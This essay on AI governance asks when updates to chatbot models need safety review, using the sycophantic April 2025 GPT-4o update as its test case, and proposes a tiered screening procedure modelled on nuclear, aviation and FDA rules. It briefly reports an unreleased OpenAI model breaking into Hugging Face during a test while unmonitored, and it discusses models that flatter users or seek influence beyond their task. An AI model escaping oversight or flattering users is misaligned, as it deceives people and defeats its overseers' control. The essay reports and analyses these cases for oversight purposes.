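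Capability is a reasonable criterion for the risks these policies address. A model that doesn't know enough biology to help someone make a weapon won't gain that ability from a change in tone. OpenAI also pointed out that its other safety work covers many harms below the framework's threshold. But if a company reviews only the changes covered by its catastrophic-risk policy, almost every personality change will go unreviewed.

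The first version of OpenAI's framework also tracked persuasion. In version 2, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, along with its research on how models affect emotional well-being, saying these risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by the company's reasoning. He also had OpenAI's model o3 evaluate the argument, and its output included a recommendation to bring persuasion back, at least as a subject for research.

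Keeping persuasion in the framework would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update nine days later. The old Critical threshold applied to a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interests. The updated GPT-4o mostly agreed with what people already believed, which is easier.

### The unfinished rewrite

Version 2 still appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published, but the company is replacing it. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), this came after OpenAI found that its next flagship, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and after an unreleased model, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

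The changes OpenAI announced at the time mainly concern training and internal use. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes tighter limits on network access and continuous monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the process stops.

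OpenAI has continued to use the old thresholds. In version 2, it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

The Hugging Face incident is an argument for changing the rule on incremental updates, though it is not known whether the next version will do so. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A rule that calls for a full assessment after an "unexpectedly" large gain has a similar weakness. If the company runs its thorough tests only when it suspects a large gain, it will skip them when it underestimates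 the gain.

### Changes in behaviour under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code's chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

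The Code distinguishes between a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding a security flaw. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as making up facts or manipulating people. An affordance is something the model's circumstances make possible, such as running programs with a tool it has been given. Sycophancy, the problem with GPT-4o, is a propensity under these definitions.

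Under Measure 1.2, companies that sign the Code assess a model throughout its life, at two levels of depth. They run lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points they choose, such as a date, a stage of development or a change in the tools the model can use. Measure 1.1 requires each company to describe and justify these choices. If the lighter tests, monitoring after release or a serious incident point to a problem, the company looks more closely and may need to carry out a full assessment.

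In a full assessment, the company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again. It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still holds, so a company that has changed a model's tone need not repeat a biology test that the change could not have affected.

Measure 7.6 determines when an existing model needs another full assessment. Each company gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation "has been materially undermined". One of the Code's examples is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances from further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer. OpenAI's April update involved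 further post-training, Google gave its Antigravity agent new tools in September 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro was apparently an existing model with more computing power per answer.

If the company made the change deliberately, it has to finish both the full assessment and the new report before releasing the change. No other rule discussed here is as strict about timing. The AI Office may not see the new report until after the release, because the company has five business days to send the report after approving it internally. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and take up to 15 business days to send the full one.

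There is also a deadline that does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. For its most capable models, a company must provide an updated report at least every six months, with three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the company has identified.

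Appendix 2 sets out the third exception. Broadly, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and the company must not foresee any new way for it to cause harm or know of any difference that would increase the risk. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Commission published the Code. Allowing older models is a weak point, because a company can use one as a standard of safety without having assessed it under the Code, although it must still have no good reason to think the older model's risks are unacceptable.

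The Code applies to models and mentions the software around them mainly as something to take into account. But its definition of a model can cover several versions, including widely used versions and those with different tools or protections. A company must also include the system prompt in its Model Report, so editing the prompt technically makes the report out of date. The edit requires a new assessment only if its effect is material.

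### How OpenAI has applied the Code

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets the European and Californian rules. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The new framework adds rules on when the company updates its reports, and these are weaker than the Code's in several places.

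| Point | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of changes that call for a new report | Material changes in capabilities, propensities or affordances; changes in use; serious incidents | Material changes in capabilities; changes in use that materially increase risk; serious incidents |
| Timing for a deliberate change | Assessment and report finished before release | Report updated "as appropriate" after an assessment; no link to the release date |
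| Every six months | A new report, with three exceptions | A decision on whether a new report is needed |
| First exception | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
| Lighter tests | Required at trigger points the company has justified | OpenAI "may" run them, for example when it releases an updated model |

OpenAI's wording omits the word "propensities", which is its most important difference from the Code for updates. If OpenAI retrained a model so that it flattered people more but was no better at anything else, the first exception to the six-month rule would apply under OpenAI's wording, because the model's capabilities would be the same, but not under the Code, because a propensity would have changed.

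An employee who used OpenAI's public framework to decide whether an update needed a new report would get a different answer from one who used the Code. But the public framework is an incomplete guide to OpenAI's obligations and practice. It introduces its list of changes with "for example", and it summarizes a fuller framework that the AI Office can see. OpenAI also remains bound by the Code it signed, whatever the summary leaves out. In practice, it has done more than the framework requires, such as running alignment tests on its October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

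OpenAI is also cautious about testing for harmful manipulation, one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than evaluations beforehand. That argument is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on users' intentions, but less convincing for a model that flatters people without being asked to, because a test before release can measure that.

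### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's SB 53, the first US state law specifically about the safety of frontier models, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one (quoted in the law firm Goodwin's guide, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). The report is due before or at the time of release (Mayer Brown, 2025). Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also assess catastrophic risk for both kinds of release (National Law Review).

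Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company's official framework under the law, defines "substantially modified". The state's Department of Technology has to review some of the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but the National Law Review describes this as a review of which models and developers the law covers. Developers have to interpret the phrase themselves, and there are at least three plausible ways to do so.

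One way to decide whether a modification needs review is to measure how much work the developer did on the model, such as further training. This is easy to check, but it would exclude a one-line prompt edit that changes every answer. Another way is to measure how differently the new version behaves, which fits the ordinary meaning of the law's wording better but requires a comparison with the old version. A company could also ask whether the modification affects catastrophic risk, since that is what the law is about, but then a change of personality would almost never count.

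The required assessment covers only catastrophic risk, which limits how much it matters whether a company classifies an update as a substantial modification. According to Goodwin, the threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that destroys property worth over $1 billion. The law's examples include help with weapons of mass destruction and models that escape their developers' control. A company could classify an update as a substantial modification and publish everything the law requires without ever testing for sycophancy.

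New York was still considering its own bill, the RAISE Act, when California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to the Californian law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers are therefore likely to face the same uncertainty about modified models in New York as in California.

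### The April 2025 update under each rule

The comparison below is a hypothetical test of whether each rule would have required OpenAI to do more than the safety tests it ran on HH, the staff name for a GPT-4o update, and whether the further review would have included a check for sycophancy. Of the rules that could have applied to OpenAI, only the Preparedness Framework existed when the company released HH, and no court or regulator has applied the others to that update.

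| Rule | In force in April 2025? | Would HH have needed a review? | Would the review have covered sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Yes, for Anthropic only | Perhaps, because of accumulated retraining | No |
| Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework | No | Only if HH's gains in science and coding were material | Probably not |
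| EU Code of Practice | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No | Lighter tests, at OpenAI's discretion | Unlikely |
| California's SB 53 | No | Depends on the meaning of "substantially modified" | No |

HH closely fits the footnote in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI made it by further training a model below the High threshold, and nothing suggests a large jump in capability. Even if somebody had referred HH to the Safety Advisory Group, the group would have reviewed evidence about weapons, hacking and self-improvement.

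Anthropic's six-month condition comes closer to covering the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had been retraining the model for almost a year by then. If nobody had fully reassessed it in that time, a similar rule would have called for a new assessment, however small the latest update was. But OpenAI would have been testing for catastrophic risks rather than sycophancy, which was the problem with that update.

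OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot say whether the model passed SB 53's threshold. If it did, HH could count as substantially modified because it behaved so differently. The assessment would still have been about single incidents with more than 50 victims. A model that flatters hundreds of millions of people may do a great deal of harm in total, but it would be a stretch to call all those separate conversations one incident.

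The EU Code is the hardest case. Much of its wording fits HH well. HH was ChatGPT's default model, so it was widely used. OpenAI changed it deliberately, through post-training, and its propensities shifted enough for ordinary users to notice within two days. The Code lists public mental health among the matters companies should draw on when identifying systemic risks. Its definition of harmful manipulation gives particular weight to influence that builds up over several messages and that people cannot reasonably detect, which describes flattery fairly well.

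The main objection is that the Code is about systemic risks, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Sycophancy is not, since much weaker models also flatter people, and Anthropic was already measuring it in 2022. The Code also describes harmful manipulation as "strategic", and OpenAI did not set out to distort anyone's beliefs. A supporter of the broader reading could answer that a more capable model flatters more convincingly, and that a model's reach adds to the risk under the Code. But the Code tells companies to interpret its terms with systemic risk in mind, which favours the narrower reading.

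Even on the broader reading, a company must reassess only once it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier conclusions no longer hold. Before the release, OpenAI's evidence was mostly favourable, apart from its testers' doubts, and it had no test for sycophancy. It could therefore have argued in good faith that it had no such grounds. The reference-model exception might also have helped OpenAI, since it could have compared HH with an earlier GPT-4o that was probably sycophantic too.

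The Code might have caught HH, but the capability-based rules almost certainly would not have. To catch it under the Code, OpenAI would have needed to choose the release of any retrained model as a trigger point and to include sycophancy in the lighter tests it ran there. The Code allows both but does not clearly require either.

After the release, a serious incident would have given OpenAI another reason to act under the Code. Companies must report such an incident to the AI Office if they suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model led to it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The incident is also a ground for a new assessment. In April 2025 OpenAI would have withdrawn HH well before either deadline, so the reporting duty would have mattered mainly for harms the company learned about later.

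### What the attorneys general asked for

In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and several other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs from their chatbots. They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before releasing them and to allow audits by independent auditors who could publish their findings without company approval. They also asked the companies to publish timelines for detecting and responding to harmful outputs, and to directly notify people who had received them. They warned that companies that failed to add safeguards might be breaking state law.

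Unlike the other texts, the letter focuses on what a model says to people, so it would apply to HH without any argument about thresholds or systemic risk. But it is a request, and a company that agreed to it would still have to decide which updates to retest.

In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI over the same kind of behaviour. Their reported claims concern ChatGPT's design and the harm that followed, and do not include a failure to review a particular update. The states have to prove that OpenAI broke the law, whereas a rule like Measure 7.6 requires the company to justify a change before anyone uses it.

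## Deciding which changes count as a launch

None of the existing rules would clearly have required a sycophancy check on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so a company that wants to catch similar updates needs its own definition of a launch. It could count a change as a launch when the product gets a new name, the model's weights change, the model becomes more capable, its behaviour measurably changes, or enough people will use the result. Each of these definitions misses some of the changes that have caused trouble since 2025.

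### Five definitions of a launch

A new name is the easiest trigger to apply, because anyone can see it without running a test. It covers flagships and most point releases, as well as GPT-5.4 Pro, which had its own name but apparently the same weights as the ordinary GPT-5.4. But a company can avoid a review by keeping the old name, as OpenAI did for the five major updates it made to GPT-4o in its first year. OpenAI called these "mainline updates", and it did not announce the April one proactively because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle".

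A company could count any change to a model's weights as a launch. Such changes are almost as easy to detect as a new name, since an engineer can compare two files. This definition covers every retraining, including the April 2025 update, but misses changes to prompts, default settings and the surrounding software, which caused the incidents at xAI and Anthropic. It requires more reviews than a naming rule because companies retrain models often, sometimes for narrow purposes. A team could also avoid review by making a personality change in the system prompt instead of through training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that personality changes made this way can also increase errors.

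Company policies usually require a full assessment when a model becomes more capable. This rule catches new dangers whether they come from training or from more computing power per answer, but it misses most changes in the model's manner. The full assessment is expensive because it can involve outside experts and laboratory studies. A company can also make a gain look smaller by testing the model at a low thinking level or without the tools that customers will give it.

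Defining a launch as a measured difference in behaviour comes closest to what users experience, and it works whichever part of the system caused the difference. But a company finds only the differences it tests for. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025, so it might have measured little change. A company also has to test every change before it knows which ones need a review. The Decoder reported that in 2025 OpenAI said it lacked research methods for tracking subtle changes at scale and described its updates as an "artisanal, multi-person effort". A company could game this definition by choosing insensitive tests, or by comparing each version only with the one just before it, so that small differences are never counted together.

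The number of people exposed matters because even a rare harm affects many people when the audience is large. If an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, a chatbot with 500 million weekly users will harm 5,000 people a week. But defining a launch by audience size would miss a dangerous model with few users, and would cover nearly every change, however trivial, to a product as popular as ChatGPT. A company could also stay below the limit by releasing an update in small stages, so it should count the audience it expects at the end of the rollout.

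| Change | New name | Changed weights | Capability gain | Measured difference | Many people exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | Yes | Probably not | Only with a sycophancy test | Yes |
| Emergency prompt for GPT-4o, April 2025 | No | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic's load-balancing change, August 2025 | No | No | No | Only with tests on the live system | Possibly |
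| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Yes | Apparently not | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Length limit in Claude Code, April 2026 | No | No | No | Only with broader tests | Possibly |

A company could treat a change as a launch if it met any of the five definitions. That would cover most of these cases, but it would also put many harmless changes through the review meant for a flagship model, because a yes-or-no definition allows only one depth of review. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices have dealt with this problem for decades by sorting changes into classes.

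### How other fields sort changes

The rule for American nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.59, lets an operator make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first. It relies on each plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its operator has analysed. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, the operator needs approval if the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet any of eight criteria. They cover changes that would:

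- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the report already covers (four criteria)
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the methods of analysis that support the plant's safety case.

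The criterion on evaluation methods is worth copying, because a company can make a change look safe by changing the test. A nuclear operator may adjust a method without approval only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or if the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose. The rule also covers temporary experiments, which for an AI company would include A/B tests. An operator that decides it doesn't need approval must write down why and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months.

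Aviation has a simpler division. Under 14 CFR 21.93, a change to an aircraft's approved design is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major, so a doubtful case doesn't become minor by default. Under eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, manufacturers can get minor changes approved quickly by a method that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts. For a major change, they must provide data and show that both the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements. A change that may make certain aircraft noisier also counts as an "acoustical change", even if it is otherwise minor.

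The FAA considers a change together with all previous relevant changes when deciding whether it is significant enough for newer safety standards to apply. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA's guidance includes a section on the cumulative effects of successive changes (FAA, 2022).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products closer to AI. Before selling many kinds of medical device in the United States, a manufacturer must submit a 510(k), a notification the FDA must clear. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is non-binding guidance on when an update needs a new 510(k). It treats every software modification as a design change, whether the manufacturer calls it a patch, a "hot fix" or a "tweak".

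The manufacturer first considers what it intended the change to do. If it meant to significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it probably needs a new submission, even if the change is an improvement. Otherwise it looks for unintended effects. If this assessment finds no need for a submission, the manufacturer runs its routine tests and goes through the questions again if any result is unexpected. Good test results can't overturn an assessment that found a possible significant effect.

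The FDA also tells manufacturers to compare each new version with the one it last cleared, rather than with the previous update. Suppose each update to a chatbot raises its rate of harmful answers by half a percentage point, and a rise of more than one point requires a review. A company that compares each version with the previous one will never trigger a review, even though the rate will be three points higher after six updates. If it compares each version with the last reviewed one instead, the third update will trigger a review. The nuclear rule is weaker here because its baseline includes changes the operator has already made under the rule.

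In December 2022, Congress gave device makers another option, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its device and, once the FDA has authorised it, can make the planned changes without a new submission for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers these plans for devices that use AI. A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA recommended a limited number of specific, testable changes, with the test criteria set in advance. If a retrained model doesn't meet those criteria, the manufacturer can't rely on the plan to release it.

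### What carries over to AI

These rules depend on a written description of the product. A nuclear operator has a list of possible accidents and can ask whether a new valve makes any of them more likely. No equivalent exists for a chatbot. OpenAI's Model Spec states aims, and a system card reports results on selected tests, but nobody can list every question people will ask or every way an answer might harm them. A reviewer therefore can't work out on paper whether a new line in a prompt will cause "more than a minimal increase" in bad advice. Someone has to test the model, and the tests will cover only the problems people have thought of.

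Restoring an earlier version is also less reassuring for an AI model than for a medical device. According to the FDA, a fix that only returns a device to its cleared specification is unlikely to need a new submission. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o's earlier weights exactly, but that version was probably sycophantic too.

Some of the FDA's advice suits AI. The FDA notes that software failures are systematic, so traditional statistics can't give their probability. It advises manufacturers that can't estimate how likely a harm is to judge the risk by severity alone. AI companies often can't estimate the likelihood of harm in rare conversations, such as those in which a user describes a delusion.

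Change plans suit narrow updates better than broad ones. A company could agree in advance that it may retrain a model to use fewer bullet points, as long as a fixed set of safety scores falls by no more than a stated amount. HH, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, would not have qualified, because its engineers also wanted to improve vague qualities such as intuition.

Even in established fields, regulators and companies disagree about how to classify changes. The FDA admitted that it and manufacturers had sometimes interpreted "major" and "significant" differently. A trade association complained that the FAA's draft advice on classifying changes "appeared to introduce more uncertainty", according to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010). An AI company should expect similar disputes and keep a record of its past decisions and the reasons for them, so that it treats similar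 changes alike.

AI companies differ most from nuclear operators and device makers in who checks their screening. Nuclear operators and device makers also screen many of their own changes, but the NRC receives summaries from nuclear operators, and FDA investigators can demand device makers' records. Few outsiders have similar access to an AI company's decisions. Without it, a good procedure depends heavily on people inside the company who are willing to say no.

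### A proposed screening procedure

The procedure below adapts these rules to a company that changes its models every week. The time limits and proportions are starting points, and the company should adjust them as it learns how often its reviews find problems.

The company keeps a register of every change that can alter the outputs users receive, including A/B tests and changes that engineers expect to have no effect. The owner of each change then answers six questions in writing, and someone from another team checks the answers.

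1. Does the company intend to change how the model treats people, what it refuses or how it handles a risky subject?
2. Could the change make a known harm more frequent or more serious?
3. Has anyone, including a hands-on tester, described a possible failure that no current test would detect?
4. Does the change undermine an assumption behind earlier test results, or alter the tests themselves?
5. Could it add a dangerous capability or weaken a protection against one?
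6. Would any answer be different if the change were considered together with everything released since the last full review?

If all the answers are no, the change gets a light review. "Yes" or "don't know" to any question leads to at least a standard review. A new flagship, or a "yes" to question 3 or 5, leads to a full one. The next section covers the tests in detail, but the three depths differ roughly as follows:

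- A light review is a set of automated tests on the complete system, which takes about an hour.
- A standard review adds a comparison with the last fully reviewed version, hands-on testing and approval by a named person outside the team that made the change.
- A full review adds new tests for whatever is new, attempts by people inside and outside the company to make the system fail, and severe-risk tests unless earlier results clearly still apply.

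After the tests, the owner answers the questions again. This step comes from the FDA's guidance and matters more for AI, where the first answers are partly guesses. It also lets testers' doubts formally affect the review. HH would have started with a standard review because OpenAI meant to change how the model responded. If a tester had then said that the model flattered people and that no test measured this, the answer to question 3 would have become yes, and OpenAI would have had to write the missing test before release. A vaguer complaint, that the model felt "off", should at least delay approval until someone has asked the tester to explain.

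The questions leave out the number of users, because including it would mean a standard review for every server adjustment to a popular product. The number matters when an answer is uncertain. If a change will only ever reach a few hundred informed volunteers, the company can treat "don't know" as a reason to try it with them after a light review. It should not do this with a group at particular risk, such as teenagers.

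The company needs a faster route for emergencies, open only to changes that reduce a harm users are already suffering. Two people from a standing list should approve each change, and the light review, which takes only an hour, must still come first. The standard review must follow within 72 hours. If it doesn't, a senior executive must withdraw the change or extend the deadline in writing. The company records in the register that the standard review was finished after release, so that a team can't improve its figures by calling everything an emergency.

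Related small changes can share a review. For example, five edits to the same prompt in one week need one set of tests on the combined prompt, though the owner still answers the questions for each edit. The group gets the deepest review that any one edit, or the combination, requires. Following the FDA's approach, the company can release a harmless edit early if it works independently of the others. The company also gives the whole running system a standard review every three months, even if each change since the previous standard review needed only a light review.

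### Six changes put through the screen

| Change | Answer that decides | Review | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining to make the personality warmer | Question 1: yes | Standard | Full if a tester describes a failure that no test covers |
| One-line prompt edit that shortens every answer | Question 2: don't know | Standard | Light if the line only corrects a product name |
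| Cheaper numerical format for the weights | Question 4: yes, because the earlier tests used the more precise format | Standard | Light for later conversions under an agreed plan |
| Routing emotional messages to another model | Questions 1 and 4: yes | Standard | Full if the change also weakens a protection against severe misuse |
| Urgent fix for a model that encourages self-harm | Question 1: yes | Emergency route: light before release, standard within 72 hours | Ordinary standard review if the harm isn't already happening |
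| New flagship | Always full | Full | Nothing |

Even a one-line prompt change may need a standard review, because the answer to question 2 is often "don't know". The length limit in Claude Code shows why. InfoQ (2026) reported that the same edit also limited the model's final responses to 100 words or less. A model that has to be brief may leave out warnings as well as pleasantries.

When a company changes a model's numerical format, it wants the model's answers to stay the same. Any clear difference is therefore a fault, which makes the tests easier to interpret than those for a new personality. Once a conversion method has passed the tests on one model, the company can write a plan for using it on similar models, with pass marks set in advance.

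The screen would miss some problems. Anthropic's engineers regarded their load-balancing change of August 2025 as routine and would probably have answered no to all six questions. A light review would have found the problem only if it had included enough requests through the faulty route. To find such errors, the company should give a standard review to a random 5% of the changes it has marked for light review. If these reviews keep finding problems in one type of change, all later changes of that type need a standard review.

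### The case for lighter review

The most serious objection to reviews is that they also delay safety improvements. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant greatly improved its scores on mental health prompts. If a review had delayed that update by three weeks, people in distress would have spent those weeks using a model that OpenAI knew was worse. A company that counts only the harm done by bad updates will overlook this.

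The emergency route only partly answers the objection, because it suits an overnight repair but not a larger project such as the October update. In a larger project, reviewers can test early candidates while training continues, leaving only the final checks for the end. Some delay will remain, but it is worth accepting for most safety updates because a change meant to improve safety can still have side effects. When the old model is clearly dangerous and the new one has passed its light review, the company should release the new one before the full review is finished.

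Staff time is easier to deal with. Suppose a company makes 200 changes in a quarter. A light review takes one hour of staff time, a standard review 40 hours and a full review 1,000 hours. Four of the changes need a full review, 36 a standard one and 160 a light one. The company also gives eight of the 160 light-review changes a standard review as a random check.

| Policy | Staff hours per quarter |
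|---|---|
| Full review for flagships only, nothing for the rest | 4,000 |
| Three depths of review, with random checks | 5,920 |
| Full review for everything | 200,000 |

With these invented figures, reviewing every change takes about 50% more hours than reviewing only the flagships. The total depends mainly on how many changes need a standard review. If 150 did, the total would exceed 10,000 hours, and managers would soon press their staff to answer "no" more often.

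Regulators have begun to favour lighter review. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal of July 2026, would let nuclear operators make more changes without prior approval. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, operators could use numerical estimates, such as the likely frequency of core damage, to show that a change adds at most minimal risk. They could also change some methods of analysis without asking the NRC, if they followed an NRC-approved programme for checking those methods. The NRC cited the construction of two reactors at Vogtle as evidence of unnecessary work, because some requests for design changes there "may not have been important to safety".

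The NRC estimated that the whole package, which covers much more than this rule, could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The proposal was probably still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major one finalised under the same executive order.

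AI companies can't yet use this argument in full. The nuclear industry has decades of operating experience and an agreed way to calculate the risk of core damage. No AI company has published a comparable figure for the risk that an update will make its model harm people. But the principle is sound, and the random checks would provide some of the missing evidence. If a company gives 100 prompt edits of one kind a standard review and finds no problems, it has a reasonable case for giving later edits of that kind a light review.

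Tiers help least with reviewer inattention. If one change in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99.5% of the time. Careful reviewers miss things too. The bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning passed several human reviews, and Anthropic reported that neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems users described.

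Sending fewer changes to human reviewers should help, because fatigue doesn't affect the automated tests in a light review. But people still have to answer the six questions, and an owner who has typed "no" 50 times may type it again without thinking. The company can check for this by occasionally submitting a harmless test entry whose correct answer is plainly "yes" and counting how often the second person notices. If the second person usually misses it, the company should give that person fewer entries to check before it adds more questions.

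## Testing an update against earlier versions

If an updated model gives unacceptable answers to 7% of a set of difficult prompts, that could be an improvement, a decline or ordinary variation, depending on how earlier versions handled the same prompts. A standard or full review therefore needs to compare the update with at least one earlier version.

### The comparison, step by step

The company first chooses a baseline version, usually the last one that passed a full review, with the system prompt, tools and filters it had at the time. Testers should also run the version now in use, because the update will replace it. An earlier version may not be safe, as the restored GPT-4o showed, so the company also needs absolute limits, such as the highest share of harmful answers about self-harm that it will accept from any version.

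The testers then run both versions on the same prompts, with the same grader, at about the same time, rather than reusing the baseline's old scores. In October 2025, OpenAI published a score of 0.507 for the August version of GPT-5 Instant on emotional reliance. Sixteen days later, the GPT-5.1 addendum listed 0.688 for the same version and category. OpenAI did not explain the difference, which could have come from new prompts, a new grader or chance. Anyone who compared GPT-5.1's score with the October scores could have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the model. OpenAI avoided this by publishing new scores for the older versions next to those for GPT-5.1.

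Testing the baseline against itself also helps, since a model rarely answers a question the same way twice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. On 180 prompts about whether a model would seek resources or influence beyond what its task needed, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. On a test of that size, a 3-point decline after an update would be weak evidence against the update.

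The comparison should cover every reasoning setting available to users. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the one trained on mostly harmful advice gave acceptable answers to the self-interest prompts 1.2 percentage points less often, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. A large commercial model may behave differently. But companies do shorten thinking time after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2, and a test at the old setting could miss a problem that appears at the new one.

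Testers compare individual failures as well as totals. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied "negative flips", questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In one example, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and its successor chose the howler monkey. An update that fixes 30 answers and breaks 20 improves the average, but the 20 may all concern the same subject. *CASPER* (2026) recommends looking at groups of related prompts, since a single failure may be chance and an overall average is too coarse.

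Before anyone sees the test results, the company should write down which ones will block the release. Otherwise people who have worked on an update for weeks will be tempted to explain away a bad score. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool for classifiers that applies thresholds set in advance to a fixed set of tests, stored with a digital fingerprint so that any alteration can be detected. In a pilot with four successive versions, the tool flagged 16 declines, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. A chatbot's advice is harder to grade than a classifier's labels, but the company can still choose the test set, the threshold and the person who may override it in advance.

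If an update passes its tests, the company can release it to a small random group of users. The company should decide beforehand how long the trial will last and what will end it early, and it should check for harmful answers as well as measure which answers users like. Even if testers grade 10,000 conversations and find no harmful answer, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean thousands of harmful answers a day in a popular chatbot.

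The last step is to keep a tested version ready to restore, along with its prompt, tools and filters. Staff should practise restoring it, because the GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours. They should also keep more than one old version and run each new safety test on all of them, in case the most recent one has the same fault as the update. Sheng and Lu tried a partial alternative that sends only high-risk questions to the old model. But no single warning sign worked best across tasks and updates, so a company would have trouble knowing which questions to send.

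### How many prompts it takes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. With one answer per question from each model, it comes to

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, V}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect, and $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two scores. The $z$ values depend on the error rates the company accepts. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there (in either direction) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$.

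Suppose the baseline fails on 5% of prompts and the company wants to know if an update has raised that to 7%. If each version gets its own independent set of prompts, $V$ is the sum of the two variances, $p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$, so

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.07 \times 0.93)}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

The company needs about 2,200 prompts for each version. Detecting a rise of one point instead of two would take about 8,200.

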